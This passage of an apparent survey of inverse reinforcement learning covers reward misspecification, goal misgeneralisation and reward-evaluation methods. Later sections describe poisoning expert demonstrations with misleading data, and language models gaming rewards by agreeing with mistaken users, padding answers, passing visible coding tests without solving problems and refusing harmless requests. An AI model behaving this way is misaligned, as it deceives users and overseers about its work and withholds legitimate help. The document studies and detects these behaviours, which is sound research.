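All this assumes the algorithm has the right model of how the demonstrator behaves. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked how wrong that model can be before the learned reward leads to the wrong optimal policy.

An algorithm that assumes an optimal demonstrator isn't guaranteed to learn a reward with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator deviates from optimality at all. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality has that guarantee as long as, in every state, the demonstrator has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. For the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, the algorithm's model of the demonstrator can be wrong only about β, which sets how strongly the demonstrator favors better actions. The full ranking matters in practice because reinforcement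 learning often doesn't reach the best policy.

Neither assumption protects against a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment's dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a small error in either does not guarantee a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would. The 2024 paper measured errors in the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

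Shaping explains why. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.99 and the algorithm assumes 0.98. The algorithm can't distinguish a reward from the same reward with 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) added, because that is harmless shaping under its assumption. But

0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01Φ(s′).

Only the part in square brackets is harmless under the true discount factor. If Φ is −1,000 in some state, the remainder adds 10 points to the reward each time the agent enters that state, which far outweighs a task reward of 1.

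Rewards that specify opposite tasks can also produce almost the same behaviour. If touching the red block is worth 0.001 more than touching the blue one and β is 1, the demonstrator chooses red 50.025% of the time. If it is worth 0.001 less, the demonstrator chooses red 49.975% of the time. It would take millions of choices to tell the two rewards apart.

These worst cases show that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but not that an algorithm will learn it. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would be unlikely to learn a potential of −1,000. If only one transition in the environment can earn a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors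 in the reward, but better models reduced those errors. The article mentions that people, unlike the standard models, discount the future at an uneven rate and are often sensitive to risk.

The learned reward doesn't have to match the demonstrator's reasons if the aim is only to copy a behaviour, but it does if someone wants to know what the demonstrator values or to use the reward elsewhere.

#### Deliberately misleading demonstrations

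Someone can also make the assumption fail deliberately. In the thesis *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, Alipanah (2025) replaced part of a set of simulated expert demonstrations with misleading ones that were statistically similar to the originals. Alipanah then inferred a reward from the mixture, trained a new policy on that reward and scored the policy with the true reward. For comparison, Alipanah also made mixtures containing demonstrations with random actions, under the same limit on how far they could differ from the expert's.

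In CliffWorld, a small grid where one wrong step can mean a fall, 10% misleading data did about as much damage as 50% random data. Four Rooms, a larger grid with longer episodes and a milder penalty, was less affected. Performance there fell sharply only when there were many misleading demonstrations and they could differ considerably from the expert's. A preliminary attempt to automatically separate misleading demonstrations from the expert's worked less well in CliffWorld, where the damage was greater.

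The simulated attacker knew the true reward and the learning algorithm, which a real attacker often wouldn't. Still, a practitioner who held back some of the contaminated recordings for testing would probably not notice the problem, because those recordings would contain the same misleading behaviour. At least some test data should come from a source the practitioner trusts.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

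Even a perfect reward doesn't ensure that the agent learns the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

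Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, just as "red" and "left" both fitted every picture. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of training levels made the failure much less common.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the agent lost reward by running past the coin and the reward in CoinRun was correct, so inspecting the reward would have revealed no fault.

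When an agent with a learned reward fails in a new scene, either the reward or the policy could be at fault. To find out which, a tester can use the learned reward to score the scene arranged as intended and as the agent left it. If the intended arrangement scores higher, the reward is right about this scene and the policy is at fault.

### Why average accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose a reward model classifies 99% of successes and 99% of failures correctly. If an agent visits 10,000 states, of which 100 are successes, the model rewards 99 of the successes and 99 of the 9,900 failures, so half of the states it rewards are failures. A model that never gave reward would also be 99% accurate on these states.

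An agent in training also searches for reward. If each wrong state has a 1% chance of being a false positive, the chance of meeting at least one among n wrong states is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is 63% for 100 states and 99.996% for 1,000. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it is still 63% for 1,000 states.

The formula assumes that the states are independent, but successive camera frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames may amount to only a few dozen independent tries. On the other hand, a policy doesn't draw states at random. Once it has earned reward from a false positive, training leads it back there, and a partly correct score may lead it there in the first place. The formula also assumes that the rate measured on the test data applies to the states the agent reaches, which may look quite different.

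A test with no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If the learned reward wrongly accepted 1% of failures, a test on 300 independent failures would still find no false positives about 5% of the time. Ruling out a false-positive rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million independent failures.

### Testing with labelled states and high scores

A practical first test is to run the reward model on labelled successes, failures and near misses that were left out of its training data. A near miss differs from a success in one important respect. For example, the gripper stops just short of the red block, or touches a blue block in the same place. The test set should also include cases that break any accidental pattern in the training examples, so here it would contain all four rows of the table.

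The tester should report results for each group separately. If a set contains 970 easy failures and 30 near misses, a model that gets every near miss wrong can still be 97% accurate. This test is easy to run and shows what kind of mistake the model makes, but it can find only mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

In the next test, the tester freezes the reward model and collects states from several different policies. A person then inspects the highest-scoring states, as during training. Grouping similar states first helps, because the top 50 may otherwise be 50 frames of the same moment. This test can reveal exploits that nobody anticipated, but only in states that at least one of the policies has reached. It still misses correct states with low scores and anything hidden from the camera.

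### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

A stronger test is to train a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward and judge its behaviour without using that reward. The original policy and discriminator developed together, so the discriminator may give sensible scores only near the states that policy visited. A new policy starts out clumsy, passes through other states and may find other exploits. GAIL's final discriminator fails this test because, by design, it is constant if training succeeds, which leaves a new policy with nothing to learn from.

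The result depends on the training as well as the reward. Wang, Ou and colleagues point out in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026) that a good reward can look bad because the learning algorithm was unstable or badly tuned. A bad reward can also look good if the score used to judge the policy is easy to earn. For example, a constant reward kept a simulated robot hopping. Training several policies with different random seeds helps separate these causes but multiplies the computation required. Even then, a reward that passes with a weak learning algorithm may fail with a stronger one that searches more thoroughly.

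A new policy trained in the same scenes as before also can't reveal a confounded reward. If the red block is always on the left in those scenes, a robot rewarded for touching the left block will touch the red one every time. The tester therefore has to change the scenes, and then the dynamics, and train again on the frozen reward. AIRL's disabled ant and AGILE's immovable blocks were tests of this kind.

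A test works best when it changes one thing at a time. If the tester swaps the blocks, changes the lighting and makes the floor slippery all at once, a failure doesn't show which change mattered. Retraining the policy after each change also helps to separate the reward's effects from behaviour the policy learned earlier. Success supports the reward only for the changes tested, since behaviour in one environment guarantees little about behaviour in another. Some changes may also alter what people want. If the red block becomes hot, a reward that still favours grabbing it has transferred correctly, but the robot's owner may no longer want it grabbed.

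### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers have also looked for ways to compare rewards directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one reward from another doesn't work. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the task, and rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are numerically close even though one encourages a behavior and the other discourages it.

Adam Gleave and colleagues published the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) in 2021. It first converts each reward to a standard form in which potential-based shaping makes no difference. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

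distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, 0.5 for a correlation of 0.5, and 1 for exact opposites. STARC, the measure that Skalse and Abate used to study misspecification, also accounts for how the environment works, so it can ignore changes that only move reward between an action's possible outcomes.

Because EPIC averages over transitions, a rare exploit can have little effect on the distance. Suppose the true reward, after standardisation, is 1 on 5,000 of 10,000 transitions and 0 on the rest, and the standardised learned reward differs only in being 1 on 50 of the transitions where the true reward is 0. The correlation is 0.99 and the distance only 0.07, yet an agent that found one of those 50 transitions and could repeat it would collect the full reward without doing the task. The result also depends on which transitions the tester chose. Both measures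 need the true reward for comparison, so researchers can use them only in experiments where they already know it.

#### Scoring a reward without the true one

Wang and colleagues propose a score that needs only pairs of recordings, one good and one worse, that begin in the same state. Their method, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), creates a series of policies from bad to good and checks whether the candidate reward ranks them in that order:

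1. Estimate from the good recordings how valuable each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
2. Clone the behaviour in the worse recordings to get the first policy.
3. Shift this policy a little towards the more valuable actions, and repeat until it behaves like the expert.
4. Select several policies along the way, run them in the environment and add up the candidate reward that each collects.
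5. Calculate the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other.

In the third step, the new probability of an action is proportional to its old probability times exp(advantage/α), where α controls the size of the step. With an α of 1, two equally likely actions with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 end up with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The paper proves that every such step improves the policy under the true reward if the estimated values are exact. With five policies, a candidate reward that swaps two neighbouring policies gets a score of 0.9.

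The researchers tested PPAC in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must find a key and unlock a door to reach a goal, and on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. They compared it with TAC, an earlier measure that checks only whether the better behaviour in each pair gets the higher reward. The altered rewards added a small or large bonus for something irrelevant, such as visiting another square or holding the robot's body at a certain height.

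| Candidate reward | DoorKey, TAC | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, TAC | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

TAC gave both altered rewards the maximum score, while PPAC ranked all the candidates correctly. The last row is odd because one would expect an uninformative reward to score near 0, not reverse the ranking. In DoorKey, a constant reward may have favoured the worse policies because they took longer to finish. That wouldn't explain the HalfCheetah result, since episodes there normally have a fixed length.

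The paper also reports that STARC failed to identify the shaped reward as equivalent to the true one, giving distances of 1.32 and 0.67. By definition, the STARC distance between equivalent rewards is zero, and in Skalse and Abate's version it never exceeds 1. The failure is therefore probably due to how the researchers estimated the distance, and is weak evidence against the measure itself.

PPAC needs accurate estimates of the expert's values, which are hard to get from few recordings. It also assumes that the good recordings come from an optimal expert. Wang and colleagues describe a high score as more a necessary condition for a good reward than a sufficient one, because it covers only the kinds of situation in the recordings. If the target block is red and on the left in every recording, and each policy in the series touches it more reliably than the last, then a reward for touching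 the red block and a reward for touching the left block rank the policies identically, and both get a perfect score.

### Training against several rewards at once

If several rewards pass all the tests, a designer doesn't have to choose one. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) introduces Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), which trains a single policy to do reasonably well under every reward that fits the demonstrations closely enough.

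The protagonist is the policy the designer wants to use. The antagonist is a second policy that learns to score as highly as possible under the current reward. The difference between their returns is the protagonist's regret:

regret = J(antagonist, r) − J(protagonist, r).

The algorithm searches the permitted rewards for the one with the largest regret and trains the protagonist to reduce that regret. It then searches again, so the protagonist can't rely on the peculiarities of a single reward.

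Suppose the permitted rewards are "red" and "left", and the robot trains in a scene with the red block on the right and the blue block on the left. Touching only the red block earns 1 under "red" and 0 under "left", so the largest regret is 1. If the robot touches the red block and then the blue one, it earns 1 under "red" and perhaps 0.9 under "left", because the second touch comes later. The largest regret is then 0.1, so PAGAR ranks this behavior higher. This compromise is sensible if the extra touch is harmless, but it fails the task if the robot must leave the blue block alone.

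In two grid worlds where the agent could see only a small area around it, PAGAR learned good policies from ten demonstrations with less training than either GAIL or GAIL with an information bottleneck. It also learned faster than the bottleneck version from a single demonstration. In another test, the demonstrations came from a simple maze but the agents trained in mazes with more walls or several rooms, and PAGAR again did better than the other methods.

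Zhou and Li also added PAGAR to RECOIL, a method that learns from existing recordings without further practice. The table gives averages over four runs and the variation between runs.

| Simulated robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.9 ± 2.7 | 111.2 ± 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.8 ± 17.6 | 92.9 ± 0.1 |
| Walker2d | 108.4 ± 0.0 | 108.4 ± 0.1 |
| Ant | 113.3 ± 2.8 | 121.0 ± 5.9 |

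On HalfCheetah, PAGAR made the results much more consistent as well as better on average, while on Walker2d it made no difference.

PAGAR is guaranteed to find an acceptable policy only if the set of rewards includes at least one that ranks acceptable policies above unacceptable ones, and some policy does fairly well under every reward in the set. Zhou and Li expect these conditions to be easier to meet for tasks with a clear success or failure, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. The designer has to choose how closely a reward must fit the demonstrations to enter the set. If the limit is too strict, it may exclude the intended reward, and if it is too loose, no policy can satisfy every reward in the set. Since nobody knows which reward is the intended one, Zhou and Li suggest starting with a strict limit and adjusting it based on how well the resulting policy performs, which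 still requires someone who can judge the policy's behaviour.

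## Using induced rewards to train language and image models

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but a language model can learn from good answers that people have written, as a robot learns from demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to language models. The state is the prompt and the text written so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The policy is the language model itself, which gives every possible token a probability. A demonstration is a prompt paired with a good answer written by a person or a stronger model.

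Practice is much easier for a language model than for a robot. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so a program can always compute the next state, and the model can write as many practice answers as its owner can pay for. The only missing part is the reward, which usually comes once, at the end, because a partial answer is hard to judge.

### Covering every answer or settling on one

The usual way to learn from good answers is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in a demonstration given the text before it. This is behavioural cloning. Sun and van der Schaar show that it minimises the KL divergence

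KL(demonstrations ‖ model) = average of log(p_demo / p_model) over the demonstrated answers.

Adversarial training with the reward log D − log(1 − D) minimises the divergence in the other direction:

KL(model ‖ demonstrations) = average of log(p_model / p_demo) over the model's own answers.

The second version needs a discriminator because nobody knows p_demo for an answer that the model has just written.

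Both divergences are zero if the model copies the demonstrators perfectly, so the choice between them matters only when it can't. Suppose 49.5% of the demonstrations solve a problem by method A, 49.5% use method B and 1% muddle the two. A small model can either spread its answers evenly over all three or use method A almost every time:

| Model's answers | A | Muddle | B | Fine-tuning's divergence | Adversarial divergence |
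|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Mostly method A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Fine-tuning favours the first model, even though a third of its answers are muddled, because it heavily penalises leaving out method B. Adversarial training favours the second because it penalises answers that the demonstrators rarely give. This is an advantage if any correct solution will do, but a drawback if the user wants variety.

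### When the discriminator learns who wrote the answer

A discriminator learns whatever separates the two sets of answers, and quality may be the least of it. Suppose that human answers average 300 words and the model's average 200, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100. If the discriminator sees only the length L, the best it can do gives the reward

log D − log(1 − D) = (L − 250) / 100.

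A typical human answer earns 0.5, a correct answer of 150 words earns −1, and a wrong answer of 1,000 words earns 7.5. If the discriminator stays fixed, the model learns to write longer and longer answers, and the reward gives it no incentive to make them correct.

If the discriminator keeps training, the model eventually stops padding its answers. Once they average 1,000 words with the same spread, the best discriminator gives a reward of 0.07 × (650 − L), so shorter answers earn more. The model's answer lengths then drift back towards the human ones. When they match, the model has learned only how long human answers are, and every answer earns zero, whether it is right or wrong.

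Sun and van der Schaar expect real discriminators to go wrong in a similar way, because the demonstrator is usually a different kind of writer from the model. Small habits, such as a preference for certain verbs or a way of laying out an answer, can identify the source more reliably than quality does. This problem is worse when the demonstrations are compared with outputs from a model that has already been fine-tuned, because the gap in quality is smaller and habits make up more of the remaining difference.

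To fix this, they leave the demonstrations out of the discriminator's training data. The positive examples come from the model after fine-tuning and the negative ones from the same model before it. The two versions behave alike in most ways, so their differences consist largely of what the model learned from the demonstrations. The resulting reward favours answers that go further in the same direction. But it also reflects any superficial changes that fine-tuning made, so if fine-tuning lengthened the answers, the reward can favour length too.

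They tested the remedy with demonstrations from GPT-4, using about 25,600 answers for a harmlessness task and 42,700 for a helpfulness task. The models were small, GPT-2 for the first task and the two-billion-parameter Gemma for the second. The fine-tuned model wrote many answers to each prompt, and the learned reward picked the best. GPT-4 then compared these picks with the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers, and with picks made by a reward model trained on human preferences:

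| Compared with | Harmlessness: win, tie, loss | Helpfulness: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model's ordinary answers | 68%, 15%, 18% | 93%, 4%, 3% |
| Picks by the preference-trained reward | 42%, 35%, 23% | 32%, 30%, 38% |

The learned reward clearly improved on fine-tuning. It did about as well as the preference-trained reward without using preference labels, scoring better on one task and slightly worse on the other. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so a reward that favoured GPT-4's style would also have done well. The researchers designed this comparison as a stress test, in which selecting answers by reward led to picks far from the fine-tuned model's usual output. Even so, they used the reward only to choose among finished answers, and this workshop paper doesn't report training a policy on it.

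### Copying a model seen only through its answers

Companies often want a small model to imitate someone else's larger one. They can buy the larger model's answers but can't see its output probabilities. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the purchased answers as the standard method here.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead used a discriminator. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), works as follows:

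1. Collect the large model's answers to a set of prompts. This model is the teacher.
2. Fine-tune the small model, the student, on these answers for one pass through the data. Meanwhile, train a discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score.
3. Have the student write eight answers to each prompt, and let the discriminator score them.
4. Update the student to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.
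5. Update the discriminator to score the teacher's answer above the student's, and return to step 3.

The discriminator here gives each answer a score d, which isn't a probability. Its loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(d_teacher − d_student), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss is 0.69 if both answers score the same and 0.13 if the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, the discriminator can't distinguish them by topic.

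The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the training data were about 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o scored each student's answers to 500 further prompts against its own reference answers. The teacher scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Score, fine-tuning | Score, GAD | Length, fine-tuning | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
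| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD also beat fine-tuning for every student on three sets of prompts from other sources, where fine-tuning sometimes made the student worse. In almost all comparisons, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time. The fine-tuned student's answers shared more short phrases with the teacher's but scored lower, which suggests the student had copied the wording more than the substance.

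Part of GAD's lead may come from a bias toward longer answers in the judge, since the scores are not adjusted for length. GAD's answers were longer than the teacher's for every student, and the two Llama models, whose answers grew least, also gained least. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o scores to choose which version of each student to report, among those whose answers were of acceptable length.

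They then fine-tuned the student, trained a discriminator on its answers and froze the discriminator. The result was similar to the length example. After about 300 steps of training on the frozen reward, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

However, a discriminator trained only on the latest answers can forget old failures. If a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing questions instead, invented answers disappear from the discriminator's training data, although the student could easily return to them. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes half of each discriminator batch from a store of earlier answers. The student still trains only on its new ones.

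In their worked example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time, the latest student gives it 20% of the time, and B is the only other answer. The best discriminator scores A 2.77 points above B. If half the student data comes from earlier versions that gave A 50% of the time, the gap is 2.01, so the reward reacts less to one update. In their experiments, stored answers raised the win rate by 1 to 2 percentage points over GAD-style training with the same discriminator computation. The number of times the discriminator did worse than chance fell from six to one.

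*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) attributes the main difficulty to how scores are converted into training signals. The usual update subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.51, the results are −1 and 1, the same as for scores of 0.1 and 0.9. A meaningless difference in scores can therefore affect the student's training as much as an important one. The evidence on GAD and the evidence on stored answers each come from a single preprint.

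### Learning to reason without a verifier

Some tasks have a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. Others often have plenty of expert answers, but these rarely include the thinking that led to them, so fine-tuning on them teaches a model the conclusions but not how to reach them.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method in which one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy generates its own reasoning before answering a question, but only the answer is rewarded. The critic reads the question with the expert's answer and the policy's answer, and reasons about which is the expert's. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, and the critic receives 1 if it picks the expert's.

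The critic can also declare a tie, which earns both roles part of the reward. With the best values the researchers tried, the critic gets 0.55 for a tie and the policy gets 0.6, so the critic gains by naming an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. Without ties, a critic that saw two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy would get 0 or 1 at random instead of a steady 0.6.

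Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains general mathematics problems. In the poetry task, GPT-5 judged how often the model's poem was better than the expert's. The table also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate critic and trains the model to prefer the expert's answers to its own.

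| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry wins, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Repeated DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Training with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | n/a |

RARO did much better than fine-tuning on all three tasks. It came close to training with a verifier on Countdown, where the model learned to try combinations and backtrack when a total was too high. On DeepMath, fine-tuning lowered the 7B model's accuracy, while RARO raised it by 13 points and training with a verifier raised it by 22. RARO's poems still lost to or tied with the expert's about three quarters of the time.

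The results on the two mathematical tasks may overstate how well the method works. When a question has one right answer, the critic can use the expert's answer much like an answer key to check the policy's, which is easier than judging an essay. The poetry result is closer to the intended use but depends on a single model's preferences.

Removing any part of RARO lowered its accuracy. On DeepMath with the smallest model, the full method reached 41.3%, compared with 35.7% for fine-tuning. Accuracy fell to 35.4% without the store of earlier answers that the critic trains on, and to 36.9% when the critic judged answers singly instead of in pairs. After training, using the critic to run a knockout tournament among 16 of the model's answers to each problem raised accuracy to 53.6%. The paper, which appeared at ICML 2026, doesn't compare RARO with a fixed reward model trained on the same demonstrations.

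### Image generators

*FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for images. It trained FLUX, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in a series of small steps. The demonstrations were 13,000 images from a stronger Google model, one for each prompt. After an initial round of fine-tuning, a discriminator learned to tell these images from FLUX's own.

The method has two versions. FAIL-PG uses only the discriminator's score, which it converts into GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D). FAIL-PD also uses the discriminator's gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would alter the score. This gives the generator much more detailed guidance, but the generator must be differentiable, so a model that writes an image as a series of tokens has to use FAIL-PG.

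For comparison, the researchers trained a fixed reward model on the same demonstrations and used its gradient to train the generator. The table gives scores from UniGen-Bench, which tests how well an image follows its prompt, and HPSv3, a separate model that predicts which images people will like.

| Method | Training steps | UniGen-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | – | 51.8 | 8.7 |
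| Fine-tuning | – | 58.2 | 9.3 |
| Fixed reward model | 50 | 59.8 | 10.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 400 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| FAIL-PD | 400 | 62.2 | 10.8 |
| FAIL-PG | 400 | 64.8 | 11.4 |

The fixed reward helped at first, but by step 400 the results were slightly worse than with fine-tuning alone, even though the reward had gone up. Continuing to train the discriminator avoided this. FAIL-PG leads in the table, but its results there come from shortly before its training collapsed, after about 450 steps. FAIL-PD learned more slowly but was still improving at step 2,000.

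Ma and colleagues also combined the discriminator with another reward to limit reward hacking. When they trained FLUX directly on HPSv3, the HPSv3 score rose to 12.2, but the UniGen-Bench score was only 58.5. Adding FAIL-PD raised the two scores to 12.9 and 60.9. They describe this as solving reward hacking, but the generator still followed prompts less well than with FAIL-PD alone, which scored 62.2 on UniGen-Bench.

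The demonstrations also couldn't supply abilities that the generator lacked. On the part of the benchmark that tests legible writing in images, FAIL-PD raised the score from 32 to 53, while the best competing model reached 76. Since the discriminator rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, the generator will copy any bias or harmful content in them. This paper also appeared at ICML in 2026.

### Training a detector of exploitation

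Many language models are still trained with a fixed reward model, itself trained on pairs of answers where a person marked the better one. Two 2026 preprints by largely the same team use adversarial or inverse reinforcement learning to detect when a model is exploiting such a reward.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other. The hacker is a language model trained to produce answers that the reward model scores higher than they deserve. The auditor is a small classifier that estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. Its input is the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the reward model computes its score, rather than the answer's text. The hacker gets a higher reward if the auditor also gives its answer a high A.

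The auditor's positive examples are answers that people preferred. Its negative examples come from the hacker, but some of the hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so labelling them all as exploits would repeat AGILE's problem with correct work. The researchers therefore rank them by

suspicion = (1 − C) · G.

G measures how far the hacker's answer outscores the preferred one. C measures how similarly the hacker's answer and the preferred answer differ from the rejected one, and is 1 if the two differences point in the same direction. If G is 1.5, an answer with a C of 0.9 gets 0.15, while one with a C of 0.2 gets 1.2.

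After this contest, the auditor stays fixed, and a new policy trains on the reward multiplied by the auditor's score A raised to a power γ. A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for verified exploits, although the reward model had scored both groups about equally. With γ at 2, a genuine answer with the average A for its group keeps 79% of its reward, and an exploit with the average for its group keeps 4%.

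The researchers tested three kinds of exploitation: agreeing with a user who is wrong, padding answers, and passing visible coding tests without solving the general problem. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Retrained reward" means the researchers added the hacker's answers to the reward model's training data instead of using an auditor.

| Measure | Fine-tuning | Fixed reward | Retrained reward | Auditor |
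|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a mistaken user | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Solves hidden coding tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The auditor kept nearly all the helpfulness that the fixed reward had produced and removed most of the exploitation. In coding, the model still gamed the tests almost five times as often as it did after fine-tuning. Two other models of similar size showed the same pattern.

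How well an auditor generalised depended on the exploit. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that the auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, which is 0.5 for guessing. Auditors trained on agreement and tested on padding, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. Those trained on either of these and tested on coding, or the reverse, scored only 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.84 for an auditor trained and tested on coding. An auditor trained on agreement still cut the gaming of tests from 61.3% to 48.2%, but one trained on coding cut it to 19.6%.

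The exploits also spread to other tasks. A hacker trained only to game coding tests agreed with mistaken users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although it had never earned a reward for doing so. So a designer who finds one exploit has reason to check for others.

The method requires access to the reward model's internals, which outsiders rarely have. The researchers also caution that failures caused by flawed preference data may need other remedies. The auditor stays fixed while the new policy trains, so its protection depends on the hacker having already found the exploits the policy might find.

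### Reconstructing the reward a model appears to follow

Someone who has only the finished model can't inspect its reward at all. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to infer the reward by comparing the model with the version from which its training started. If training maximised a reward R but penalised departures from the earlier version, the best policy satisfies

R = β · log(p_after / p_before) + a constant for each prompt,

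where β is the strength of the penalty. Answers that training made more common must have earned more. To estimate the reward, the researchers give a network one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier version, and train it to pick out the first. If it scores that answer 2 and the others 0, its probability of choosing correctly is e²/(e² + 4), or 65%. As in Sun and van der Schaar's remedy, both sets of answers come from versions of one model, so differences in origin are less likely to dominate.

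The team tested this on models trained with five known rewards. The reconstructed and actual rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89, and they agreed on which of two answers was better 84% to 88% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the correlation as at least 0.89 in every case, but in the results 0.89 is the maximum.) When GPT-4 compared new models trained on the reconstructed rewards with the originals, the new models won 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This is good evidence that the reconstruction captures what training encouraged, though the team acknowledges that other rewards could explain the same behaviour.

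A faithful reconstruction of the original reward also reproduces its faults. To find them, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, to split the reconstructed reward into a sum of contributions from these features. They then compare each feature's normal contribution with its contribution on known examples of hacking. They flag any feature that adds to the reward on hacked answers and whose contribution there is more than 2 standard deviations above normal. For example, they would flag a feature that normally adds 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.7 on hacked answers, because 0.7 is 3 standard deviations above normal.

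For padded answers, the 22 flagged features corresponded to patterns such as repetition and unnecessary caveats. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, the 19 flagged features included stock refusals and hedging. The total contribution of the flagged features separated hacked from normal answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward.

The researchers then continued training, penalizing answers that had the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The best earlier method in the comparison reduced unnecessary refusals to 14.5%.

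The reconstruction worked about equally well on three language models of seven or eight billion parameters. Finding the faults is harder to generalise. It takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so someone must recognise an exploit before the method can trace it to particular features.
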